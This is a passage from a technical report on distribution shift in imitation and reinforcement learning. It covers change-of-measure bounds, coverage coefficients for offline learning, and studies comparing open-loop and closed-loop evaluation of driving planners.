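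*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states the lemma with $R$ where the derivation above has $2R$. It uses the same definition of $D_H^2$ as this report, and under that definition $R$ is too small, because it would limit A's cost to 29.6, below the true 37.2. The correction is a constant factor, so it doesn't affect how bounds of this kind grow with the horizon. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves a valid version with constants 3 and $4R$, which gives 89.8 here, and *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) uses the same constants. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities* (2020) has a more general result, $\mathbb{E}_p[\phi] \le D_H^2 + \mathbb{E}_q[\phi/(1-\phi)]$ for any $\phi$ below 1, and setting $\phi = h/2R$ recovers the constants 2 and $2R$.

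Definitions of $D_H^2$ differ by a constant factor. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) puts one half in front of the sum, which changes the $2R$ to $4R$. Without the half, the paper's inequalities become $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le D_H^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}$.

The lemma is most useful at the lower end of that range. Suppose a logged driver uses two lanes equally, a learner takes the left lane 45% of the time, and the learner's error rate on the driver's states is 0.001. The total variation distance is 0.05, so the third bound allows an error rate of 0.051. But $D_H^2$ is only 0.0025, and the Hellinger lemma gives 0.007. The supremum bound is tighter still, at 0.0011, but it loses this advantage if the learner ever visits a state the driver never does. Foster and colleagues use Hellinger distance to analyse behaviour cloning because maximum-likelihood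 training controls it directly.

### The bounds compared

The last column below replaces the logged driver with one who never slips.

| Quantity | What it assumes | Driver slips with probability 0.001 | Driver never slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost of learner A | | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Uncorrected score on the driver's states | $p = q$ | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Supremum bound | $f \ge 0$, ratio at most $C$ | 43.9 | infinite |
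| Cauchy–Schwarz | finite second moments | 39.3 | infinite |
| Total variation | $0 \le f \le 1$ | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Hellinger lemma | $0 \le f \le 1$ | 47.7 | 83.5 |

Total variation gives the tightest bound here, but the ranking depends on $f$. Suppose the engineer instead wants to transfer the error rate of a road detector, which is 0.01 in both states, and she knows beforehand only that it lies between 0 and 1. The true figure is 1 error per 100 steps, and the bounds are 1.8 from Cauchy–Schwarz, 7.6 from the supremum bound, 32.8 from total variation and 38.3 from the Hellinger lemma. The first two are multiplying bounds, so they shrink towards zero as the error on the roll-in states does, while the other two never fall below a floor set by the distance between the distributions, however good the detector is.

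When the driver never slips, the supremum and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds are useless because the ratio is infinite at the ditch. The total variation bound stays finite because it already allows for the worst possible cost in every state the driver missed. It can even be informative. For learner B, which always climbs out of the ditch, the distance is 0.0098 and the bound is 1.98, while the true cost is 1.97. The Hellinger bound of 83.5 for learner A is nearly useless, since no policy's cost can exceed 100 in this world.

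### The direction of the ratio

The ratio should have the policy of interest in the numerator and the roll-in policy in the denominator. The inverted ratio can stay small even when the roll-in policy never visits states that the policy of interest reaches. For the driver who never slips, $q/p$ is 1.58 on the road and 0 in the ditch, so its largest value is only 1.58, even though the data contain no ditch states.

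The inverted ratio $q/p$ bounds the roll-in average from above in terms of the learner's average. For the driver who slips with probability 0.001, $q/p$ is at most 1.50, so $5.74 \le 1.50\,J(A)$ and A's cost is at least 3.8. This lower bound is valid, but it can't rule out a high cost.

Suppose half of a log comes from car parks that the learner will never enter, and the other half matches the learner's own state distribution perfectly. The ratio of the learner's probability to the log's is then 2 at every state the learner visits. If the log leaves out even one state that the learner visits, the ratio there is infinite. The data must therefore include all the learner's states, but can also include others. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly measures how well a sampling distribution covers the state space by the largest such ratio, with the target policies' state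 probabilities in the numerator.

Chi-squared and KL divergence also depend on the order of the two distributions. Between A and the driver who occasionally slips, $\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)$ is 2.22 and $\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.44. Total variation and Hellinger distance are symmetric.

### Single states and whole runs

One could also take the ratio over whole runs. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transitions cancel because both policies act in the same world. The ratio for a run is therefore

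$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\rho(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\rho$ is the roll-in policy. An engineer who knows both policies' action probabilities can compute this for any logged run without knowing how the world behaves. The state ratio is much harder to get, because $p(s)$ adds up every possible route to $s$.

But the ratio for runs can be enormous. If the logged driver slips with probability 0.001, learner B slips with probability 0.01, and both climb out of the ditch on the next step, then each slip multiplies the ratio by 10. A run has room for 50 slips, so the largest ratio is $10^{50}$. The supremum includes this run even though it would almost never happen. The ratio for the ditch state is only 9.9. Averaging reduces the problem only partly, since the second moment is about 1,300 for runs and 1.08 for states.

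Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a short proof that the largest ratio for a state and action at a given step is never above the largest ratio for a run. The probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that pass through that pair, so

$$\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} = \frac{\sum_{\tau \ni (s,a)} p(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \ni (s,a)} q(\tau)} \le \max_\tau \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

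A ratio of two sums can't exceed the largest ratio between matching terms. So if every run is at most $C$ times as likely under the learner as under the other policy, the same bound holds for the total probability of any set of runs. For the same reason, pooling over actions or steps can lower the maximum ratio but not raise it.

Sometimes pooling gains little or nothing. With learner A and a driver who also stays in the ditch, no run contains more than one slip, so the largest ratio for a run is 10. The ditch at step 2 also has a ratio of 10, because a driver can only be there after slipping at step 1. Averaging over the steps lowers the ditch's ratio to 7.64. If the state records the entire history, as when a language model's state is all the text so far, only one route leads to each state and there is nothing to pool. Jia and colleagues point out that the state-action ratio then amounts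 to the ratio for whole runs.

State ratios are enough for a total cost because it is a sum of one-step averages. It's less obvious that they are enough when the data record only each run's total. Suppose an engineer fits a model of one-step costs to these totals. The model could overestimate one step by 0.5, underestimate a later one by 0.5, and still fit every logged run perfectly. It seems that a new policy could encounter the first error without the second, in which case limiting the resulting error would require a ratio for whole runs.

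Jia and colleagues prove that it isn't. Let $f(\tau)$ be the model's total error on a run and $C$ the largest ratio for a state and action. Up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[|f(\tau)|\big] \lesssim \sqrt{H^3\, C\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]}.$$

The reason is the Markov property, which makes what happens after step $t$ independent of what happened before it, given the state at step $t$. If the error accumulated before that state varied a lot from run to run, later errors could not reliably cancel it, and the totals would vary too. So if the errors in the totals are small, the errors before and after any state the roll-in policy visits often must be nearly constant across runs through that state. States where this fails must be rare under the roll-in policy, and the new policy visits them at most $C$ times as often. The factor of $H^3$ is large,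 multiplying the bound by 1,000 at $H = 100$, but it grows far more slowly than a ratio that gains a factor of 10 with every slip.

### Infinite and unknown ratios

A large ratio doesn't show that a policy will fail. Learner B, like A, has an infinite ratio against the driver who never slips, yet its cost is only 1.97. A learner can also be safe without recovering well. One that slips once in ten thousand steps and then stays in the ditch for good has an infinite ratio too, but its expected cost is 0.5. The supremum is infinite whenever the learner has any chance of reaching an unvisited state, however large or small that chance is.

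Other arguments can work when the density ratio is infinite. Spencer and colleagues describe an "easy" regime in which the policy class contains the expert and there is enough data to copy it exactly, which removes the mismatch. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues bound how much worse the cloned policy can perform than the expert without using a density ratio.

The other difficulty is that the ratio is usually unknown. An engineer can get $q$ from the log, but on a real road she would have to run the learner to find $p$, and then she could add up the costs without the ratio. The total variation and Hellinger bounds have the same problem, since both distances involve $p$. Theorists often assume a cap on the ratio, for one policy or for every policy in the class, while some practical methods try to estimate the ratio from data.

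Knowing the ratio isn't enough with a small log, because the bounds hold for exact averages and a log is a sample. A log of ten runs by the driver who slips with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of containing no ditch states. If the log contains none, learner A's score on it is 1.0, and multiplying by the correct ratio of 7.64 gives a supposed upper limit of 7.6, although the actual cost is 37.2. It takes 31 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the ditch at least once.

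## How large the mismatch can be: coverage coefficients

An engineer who can't measure the density ratio can still assume an upper bound on it. Theorists call such bounds coverage coefficients and have worked out what a learning algorithm can achieve under various ones. The coefficients differ in which policy's states go in the ratio's numerator and which data go in its denominator. An early one comes from Kakade and Langford, in the paper that contains the performance difference lemma.

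### Restarts and small steps

A learner can visit too narrow a range of states to learn from. In Kakade and Langford's example, 50 states form a line, and one action in three leads towards the goal. An agent that acts at random takes three steps, on average, to get from the first state to the second. At every later state it moves back twice, on average, before it moves forward, and it has to regain the lost ground each time. The average number of steps needed to get past a state is therefore 3 plus twice the number for the state before. For $n$ states the average total is $3(2^n - n - 1)$, or $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ steps when $n = 50$.

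Learning can also make the data worse. In a second, two-state example, the agent at first spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay longer in the first, its share of time in the second falls as low as $10^{-7}$. It then has almost no data for improving its actions there, and its average reward plateaus for a long time.

Kakade and Langford's remedy is a restart distribution $\mu$, which the designer chooses and might spread evenly over all states. The agent can begin runs in states drawn from $\mu$ as well as from the task's own starting distribution $D$. Their results use rewards between 0 and $R$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so for now higher values are better and a positive advantage means an improvement. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon, and values are rescaled to lie between 0 and $R$.

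Let $\eta_\mu(\pi)$ be the expected value of $\pi$ when runs start from $\mu$, and $d_{\pi,\mu}$ the discounted state distribution of those runs. The policy advantage of a candidate $\pi'$ over the current policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{A}_{\pi,\mu}(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi,\mu}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid s)}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

This is a score on borrowed states, so it can miss what $\pi'$ would do in new ones. The algorithm, conservative policy iteration, therefore moves only part of the way:

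$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

At each step the new policy acts like $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and like $\pi$ otherwise. If $m$ is the largest absolute value of the average advantage of $\pi'$ in any single state, then

$$\eta_\mu(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta_\mu(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The first term in the bracket is the gain if the agent kept visiting the same states, and the second is a penalty for the change in the states it visits. After $t$ steps the state distribution can differ from that of $\pi$ only if the agent has already taken an action from $\pi'$, which has probability $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. For small $\alpha$ the gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step improves the policy when $\mathbb{A}$ is positive. With $\alpha = 1$ the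 bracket becomes $\mathbb{A} - 2\gamma m$. Since $\mathbb{A}$ is an average and can't exceed $m$, the theorem can't guarantee an improvement from switching completely to $\pi'$ once $\gamma$ is at least one half.

The steps it does support are tiny. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a policy advantage of 0.02, Kakade and Langford's recommended $\alpha$ is 0.00005, and the guaranteed improvement is also 0.00005.

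The full algorithm repeats this step. A subroutine, which could be an ordinary regression on estimated advantages, proposes a candidate whose policy advantage is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The agent estimates that advantage from restarts. If the estimate is large enough to be sure of an improvement, the agent takes the step; otherwise it stops. With high probability, it stops after at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ proposals, with a policy over which no other policy has a policy advantage of $2\varepsilon$ or more.

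How far from optimal is the result on the original task? Writing $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ for the largest value over all states, the guarantee is

$$\eta_D(\pi^*) - \eta_D(\pi) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left\|\frac{d_{\pi^*,D}}{d_{\pi,\mu}}\right\|_\infty \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left\|\frac{d_{\pi^*,D}}{\mu}\right\|_\infty,$$

where $\pi^*$ is now an optimal policy. By the performance difference lemma, the gap is an average of advantages over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. Replacing each advantage by that of the best available action can only raise the average and makes every term nonnegative, so the supremum bound applies and moves the average to $d_{\pi,\mu}$. There the stopping rule keeps it below $2\varepsilon$. The second inequality holds because a run from $\mu$ gives at least a share $1-\gamma$ of its discounted weight to its first state.

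With uniform restarts on the 50-state line, the last ratio is at most 50, but the guarantee is still very loose. Getting within 0.1 of optimal with $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ requires $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, which allows up to $7 \times 10^{15}$ proposals, more than the number of steps the random agent takes. However, the bound on proposals grows much more slowly with the length of the line. Doubling the line to 100 states multiplies the bound by 4 and the random agent's time by about $10^{15}$.

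Restarts also require a simulator or some other way to place the agent in a chosen state. With a poor choice of $\mu$, the algorithm can stop at a worse policy, rather than just taking longer to reach a good one. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing $\mu$ using prior knowledge of which states an optimal policy is likely to visit.

### Trust regions and policy gradients

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* keeps the small steps but drops the mixture. It proves a bound with a similar penalty for any new policy, proportional to the square of the largest total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state. The practical algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. This keeps the mismatch between successive policies small, but does not limit the mismatch between the current policy and an optimal one.

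*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves that this second mismatch is always finite if learning starts from a policy that picks every action with equal probability and only reachable states count. It can still be very large. On the 50-state line, a random agent spends about one step in $10^{15}$ at the goal in the long run, so the ratio there is about $10^{15}$.

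Trust-region methods are close relatives of policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. For these, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) names the last ratio in Kakade and Langford's guarantee the distribution mismatch coefficient:

$$\left\|\frac{d_{\pi,\rho}}{\mu}\right\|_\infty.$$

Here $\rho$ is the starting distribution on which the policy will be judged, $\mu$ is the one used for training, and $\pi$ is usually the best policy in the class. Guarantees on how fast policy gradient methods converge often contain this coefficient. As *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) explains, it is finite only if $\mu$ gives some weight to every state where the numerator is positive. When $\mu$ is uniform, it is at most the number of states. It equals 1 if training and testing both start from the optimal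 policy's stationary distribution.

Natural policy gradient rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. If the learner knows every advantage exactly, this method and trust-region methods converge at a rate that doesn't depend on the mismatch coefficient. That guarantee no longer holds when the learner has to estimate advantages from its own runs, since it may have no data from the states that matter.

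Many practical implementations add another, milder mismatch by sampling states from a distribution other than the discounted one in the theory. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025) finds that the effect is limited. Under a smoothness assumption, the squared length of the correct gradient, after normalisation, still repeatedly falls to the order of $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is small for long horizons.

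### What a fixed log has to cover

In the settings so far, the agent could run its policy. In offline reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed log, and the designer can't add states that are missing from it. The theory usually describes the log by a distribution $\mu_t(s,a)$ over states and actions at each step $t$. We write $d_\pi^t(s,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$.

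The most demanding coefficient in common use is all-policy concentrability:

$$C_{\text{all}}(\mu) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \max_{t,s,a}\ \frac{d_\pi^t(s,a)}{\mu_t(s,a)}.$$

The concentrability coefficient limits how much more often *any* policy in the class could visit a state and take an action there than the log does. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to a 2003 paper by Rémi Munos and use it to analyse fitted Q-iteration, which starts with a guess at the action-value function and repeatedly improves it by regression. The target for each logged action is its observed cost plus the lowest estimated future cost from the next state. The policy that looks best may change from round to round, so the regression has to be accurate on states that any of those policies would visit.

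Chen and Jiang prove that the number of logged transitions needed is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{C_{\text{all}}\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate value functions, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest possible value, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The number of states doesn't appear. The price is an assumption called completeness: whichever function in $\mathcal{F}$ supplies the estimates for the next state, the exact regression target must also be in $\mathcal{F}$. Adding a function to the set can break this property.

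The coefficient can be modest even when the state space is huge. If a robot moves between 100 hidden positions with 4 actions and receives a camera image that identifies its position, some data distribution has a coefficient of 400, however many different images there are. But a single bad policy can make the coefficient large. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes a choice between two actions where the log mostly contains the good one. If the bad action appears in one of every thousand log entries, the policy that always takes it makes $C_{\text{all}}$ 1,000, although learning to choose the good action is easy.

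Single-policy concentrability removes this problem by keeping only a target policy in the numerator:

$$C_{\text{one}}(\mu) = \max_{t,s,a}\ \frac{d_{\pi^*}^t(s,a)}{\mu_t(s,a)}.$$

The coefficient is 1.001 in the two-action example and exactly 1 for a log of the target policy's own runs. The corresponding algorithms rely on pessimism, which makes actions look worse the less often they appear in the log. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes a penalty roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action that appears $n$ times in the same state. The algorithm subtracts this penalty from estimated reward or adds it to estimated cost, which prevents it from choosing an untried action merely because the action's estimate happens to be too favourable.

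A low single-policy coefficient doesn't guarantee good results for every learner. A log of perfect driving on the road has a coefficient of 1 when the expert is the target, but learner A's ratio to that log is infinite because A reaches the ditch, which the log never includes. The guarantee covers algorithms designed to avoid what is missing from the log, and it needs further assumptions about how well the candidate functions can represent values.

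Pushforward concentrability doesn't refer to policies at all. It divides the probability of each possible transition by the frequency of the state where it ends:

$$C_{\text{push}}(\mu) = \max_{t,s,a,s'}\ \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\mu_{t+1}(s')}.$$

Li notes that the pushforward coefficient is never smaller than the all-policy ratio over states and can be far larger. Suppose a car starts in one of a million streets at random. Each street leads to exactly one other, and no two lead to the same street, so the car is always equally likely to be in any of them. Uniform data match every policy perfectly, so the all-policy ratio is 1. But each transition has probability 1 and each street makes up only a millionth of the data, so the pushforward coefficient is a million. The algorithm in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) relies on the stronger assumption that the pushforward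 coefficient is bounded, but instead of completeness it needs only realizability, which means that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the optimal value function.

### The best data anyone could collect

Coverage also depends on the environment. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the lowest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve:

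$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu} C_{\text{all}}(\mu) = \max_t \sum_{s,a}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi} d_\pi^t(s,a).$$

The second expression is the sum, over all state-action pairs $(s,a)$, of the highest probability with which any policy visits that pair. The proof that the two expressions are equal has two parts. If some $\mu$ has coefficient $C$, then no policy visits $(s,a)$ with probability above $C\mu_t(s,a)$, so the highest probabilities sum to at most $C$. Conversely, if $\mu_t(s,a)$ is proportional to the highest probability for each pair, the coefficient of $\mu$ equals the sum.

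Xie and colleagues study agents that collect their own data. They analyze a known algorithm called GOLF, which always tries the policy that looks best under the most optimistic value function consistent with its data. Assuming completeness and scaling the total reward of a run to at most 1, they prove that GOLF's total reward over $T$ runs falls short of an optimal policy's by at most about $H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,T\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, omitting logarithmic factors. The agent doesn't need to know which data distribution would have been ideal.

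A state-action pair counts as new until the agent's past policies have given it a total probability of $C_{\text{cov}}$ times its share in the ideal data. Those shares add up to 1, so errors on new pairs contribute at most $2C_{\text{cov}}$ in total over the course of learning at each step of the task. After that, the past policies cover the pair well enough to use a Cauchy–Schwarz change of measure.

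In environments like the robot with 100 positions, coverability is at most the number of hidden positions times the number of actions. This bound still holds if the images also contain distractions that the robot can't influence, such as passing traffic. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same coefficient to bound the amount of data needed when the agent sees only an outcome for each run.

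Coverability also depends on the policy class. Li shows that if every policy takes a default action except in at most one state, coverability can't exceed $H + 1$ in any environment with two actions. However, low coverability helps only if the learner can model values. Li also constructs a case with constant coverability in which a learner given only a policy class needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon.

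The road-and-ditch example shows how much the coefficients can differ. The table compares distributions over states only, step by step, with the perfect driver as the target policy. Neither logged driver ever gets out of the ditch.

| Coefficient | What is divided by what | Driver slips with probability 0.001 | Driver never slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-policy | Any policy's share by the log's | 1,000 | infinite |
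| Single-policy | Target policy's share by the log's | 1.1 | 1 |
| Pushforward | Transition probability by the log's share of the next state | 1,000 | infinite |
| Coverability | Any policy's share by the share in ideal data | 2 | 2 |
| Policy-gradient mismatch | Target policy's share by the share among training starts, all on the road | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 1,000 comes from the second step, when a policy that steers off the road immediately is always in the ditch and the logged driver is there in one run out of a thousand. Ideal data would be half road and half ditch, which would give a coefficient of 2. If the ratio also covered actions, the all-policy coefficient would be infinite for both logs, since neither contains an attempt to get out of the ditch.

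### Environments where no log is enough

Learning fails when a log leaves out the important states. Chen and Jiang prove the stronger result that in some environments *every* log is inadequate. Their environment is a tree in which the agent chooses one of $A$ branches at each of $H$ steps and ends at one of $A^H$ leaves. In cost terms, each leaf has a cost of 1 with probability one half, except for one leaf where the probability is lower by a small $\varepsilon$.

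An algorithm needs on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find that leaf reliably, whatever the data distribution and even if it can explore. The tree's shape is known and its transitions are deterministic, so an exploring agent could reproduce any log by itself, and even a perfect log can't make the problem easier than exploration does. Two actions and 30 steps give about a billion leaves. Completeness and realizability both hold here, so the difficulty comes entirely from coverage, with coverability at least $A^H$.

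Strong coverage can still be necessary when values are a linear function of a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb. Data that vary enough in every feature are sufficient for ordinary regression, but Che reports a theorem by Wang and colleagues that they aren't sufficient here, even when the features can represent the values of every policy. With $d$ features and $H$ steps, learning can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, or about $10^{14}$ for 10 features and 20 steps. Each estimate relies on estimates for the next state, so small errors can grow at every step back towards the start.

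### Good coverage that still isn't enough

Chen and Jiang suspected that low all-policy concentrability and realizability together wouldn't be enough without completeness, but couldn't prove it. The positive result for pushforward concentrability then cast some doubt on their conjecture. It also narrowed the search for a counterexample, because its method showed that if one existed, there had to be one with either just two candidate value functions or a set of piecewise constant ones.

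Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two candidate functions and a coefficient of at most 16. Only the first decision matters. Action 1 leads to a state that gives a reward of about 3/8 at every later step. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden set of "planted" states. From there the agent moves to state X with probability $p$ and otherwise to state Y. The reward at every later step is 1 in X and 0 in Y. The learner only has to work out whether $p$ is 1/4, which makes action 1 better, or 1/2, which makes action 2 better.

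The log contains transitions from planted states, but mixes them with transitions from unplanted ones, which no policy can reach. These lead to Y or to a further state Z. The proportions hide the answer:

| | Share of states that are planted | Planted state leads to X | Unplanted state leads to Z | Logged transitions to X, Z, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 is better | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |
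| Action 2 is better | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |

The learner could tell which case is true from the reward at Z, but the log doesn't include it. Concentrability allows this because no policy can reach Z. Without that reward, the learner can tell the cases apart only by seeing the same intermediate state more than once. If a randomly chosen intermediate state is visited twice, both visits lead to X with probability 1/32 in the first case and 1/16 in the second. With a billion intermediate states, a log of a thousand transitions will almost certainly contain no repeats. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states.

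In the earlier example, where half the log came from car parks, the irrelevant states only diluted the data and doubled the density ratio. Here the learner can't tell which states are irrelevant. Foster and colleagues call this "over-coverage". Che compares it to a cleaning robot's log that includes episodes with the robot on a shelf it could never reach by itself.

Foster and colleagues' second theorem shows that even when the samples include only states that some policy can reach, the number of samples still has to grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

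Both theorems concern logs of separate transitions. Keeping each run whole helps because the learner can add up rewards over several steps, and every logged state is guaranteed to be one a policy reached. Che reports that Tkachuk and colleagues proved in 2024 that whole runs are enough when all-policy concentrability $C$ is low and $d$ linear features can represent every policy's values. The number of runs required grows as $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$. For $C = 2$, $H = 10$, $d = 5$ and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, that is $10^{11}$ runs, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient. In 2025 Che knew of no theorem that settled whether the all-policy condition could be weakened to a single policy for whole runs, but suspected that it could.

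The theory is most complete for problems small enough to list every state. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers have only recently determined how much data such problems require in several, but not all, major settings. Learning with large state spaces and approximate value functions is much less settled. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) lists as an open problem offline learning when no candidate function is exactly right, because approximation error, limited data and poor coverage then combine in ways that existing bounds don't describe sharply. Steier advises estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy from a log, and holding off on deploying the result if coverage is poor.

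## Evidence from driving and robotics: scores on logged states against performance in use

Developers of self-driving software have large logs of human driving but no practical way to calculate the logs' coverage coefficients. They still often use those logs to score a planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes. In this open-loop evaluation, the planner proposes an action or a path at each recorded moment, but its proposals don't change what happens next in the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner controls the car, usually in a simulator, so its decisions affect the situations it meets next.

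An open-loop score can be useful even if it differs greatly from the closed-loop score, as long as it ranks planners in the right order. Researchers have therefore scored the same planners both ways and calculated the correlation, which is 0 if the two scores are unrelated and 1 or −1 if one predicts the other perfectly.

### Prediction error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The networks differed in training data, architecture and training method, and the researchers tested each one at several points during training. The open-loop score was the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips the network completed in a town and weather it hadn't trained on.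 The correlation between the two scores had a magnitude of only 0.39.

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large mistake in a turn lasts only a moment, so it hardly changes the average error.

Squared error was also a poor guide for choosing between networks. Codevilla and colleagues varied six training settings in each of two towns, and the network with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 comparisons. In one town, a network trained without regularisation (measures to prevent overfitting) had twice the error of one trained with heavy regularisation, but completed 92% of its trips, compared with 76% for the other.

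The study has some limits. The expert controlled the throttle and brake throughout. Before calculating each metric's correlation, the researchers also dropped the half of the networks with the worst open-loop scores on that metric. This narrows the range of scores, which can weaken a correlation, and means different metrics were tested on somewhat different sets of networks.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the earlier study on harder routes with 82 versions of a more modern planner. They measured closed-loop performance by the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Two metrics that had done well before had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with this score, and the best existing metric reached about 0.61. Their own metric gives more weight to errors where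 the network is uncertain. They estimate this uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output varies. The metric reached 0.69, though some of the gain may come from tuning, since it combines several errors with optimised weights. With a small remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, the unweighted action error predicted the driving score better.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the best planners in one kind of test, open-loop or closed-loop, could be the worst in the other. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planned path follows the human driver's over the next 8 seconds. Its closed-loop score is based on progress, comfort, collisions and leaving the road during 15-second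 simulated drives. Both scores run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Follows the lane and the car ahead by a fixed rule | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own motion as input | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
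| PDM-Open | Learned, from the lane's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with learned corrections after 2 seconds | 84 | 92 |

Dauner and colleagues call this a negative correlation but don't give a coefficient. The rank correlation for the first six planners works out at −0.77, and adding PDM-Hybrid weakens it to about −0.4. In one example, PDM-Open starts to extrapolate its own errors after half a second of simulation and eventually drives off the road.

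nuPlan's developers also blame distribution shift for the poor closed-loop results of learned planners. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), they add that IDM may have an unfair advantage, because the simulated traffic follows a similar rule. That advantage can't be large, since IDM scored 76 in Dauner and colleagues' tests when the other cars simply repeated their recorded movements.

These comparisons don't identify the cause of the mismatch. The recordings may lack the states a planner will reach, the metric may not measure good driving, or the planner may have learned a shortcut that works only on recordings. Separating these explanations requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed.

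### Changing the metric

PDM-Hybrid provides the clearest evidence that the metric matters. It changes PDM-Closed's plans only after the first two seconds, and the simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds. The two planners therefore drive identically, and both score 92 in closed loop. But PDM-Hybrid scores 84 in open loop and PDM-Closed scores 42, because the open-loop score covers all 8 seconds. Both are scored on the same recorded states, so state shift can't explain the difference.

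Codevilla and colleagues also tried other metrics on the same recordings. Replacing squared error with absolute error raised the correlation with driving success from 0.39 to 0.61, and counting only whether the network steered left, right or straight on raised it to 0.65. Giving more weight to errors at high speed didn't improve on absolute error.

Any score based on distance from the human's path has a further problem, which is that there is often more than one good way to drive. A planner that picks a different lane and stays safe gets a bad score. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores the consequences of a plan instead. The planner sees one recorded moment and commits to a path for the next 4 seconds. A simple simulator then moves the car along that path, while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The result is the PDM score:

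$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. A serious failure of either kind makes the whole score zero. TTC measures the safety margin to other vehicles, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. The PDM score correlated better with nuPlan's closed-loop score than nuPlan's own open-loop score did, both across all 151 planners and within each of the five types tested.

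### Changing the states

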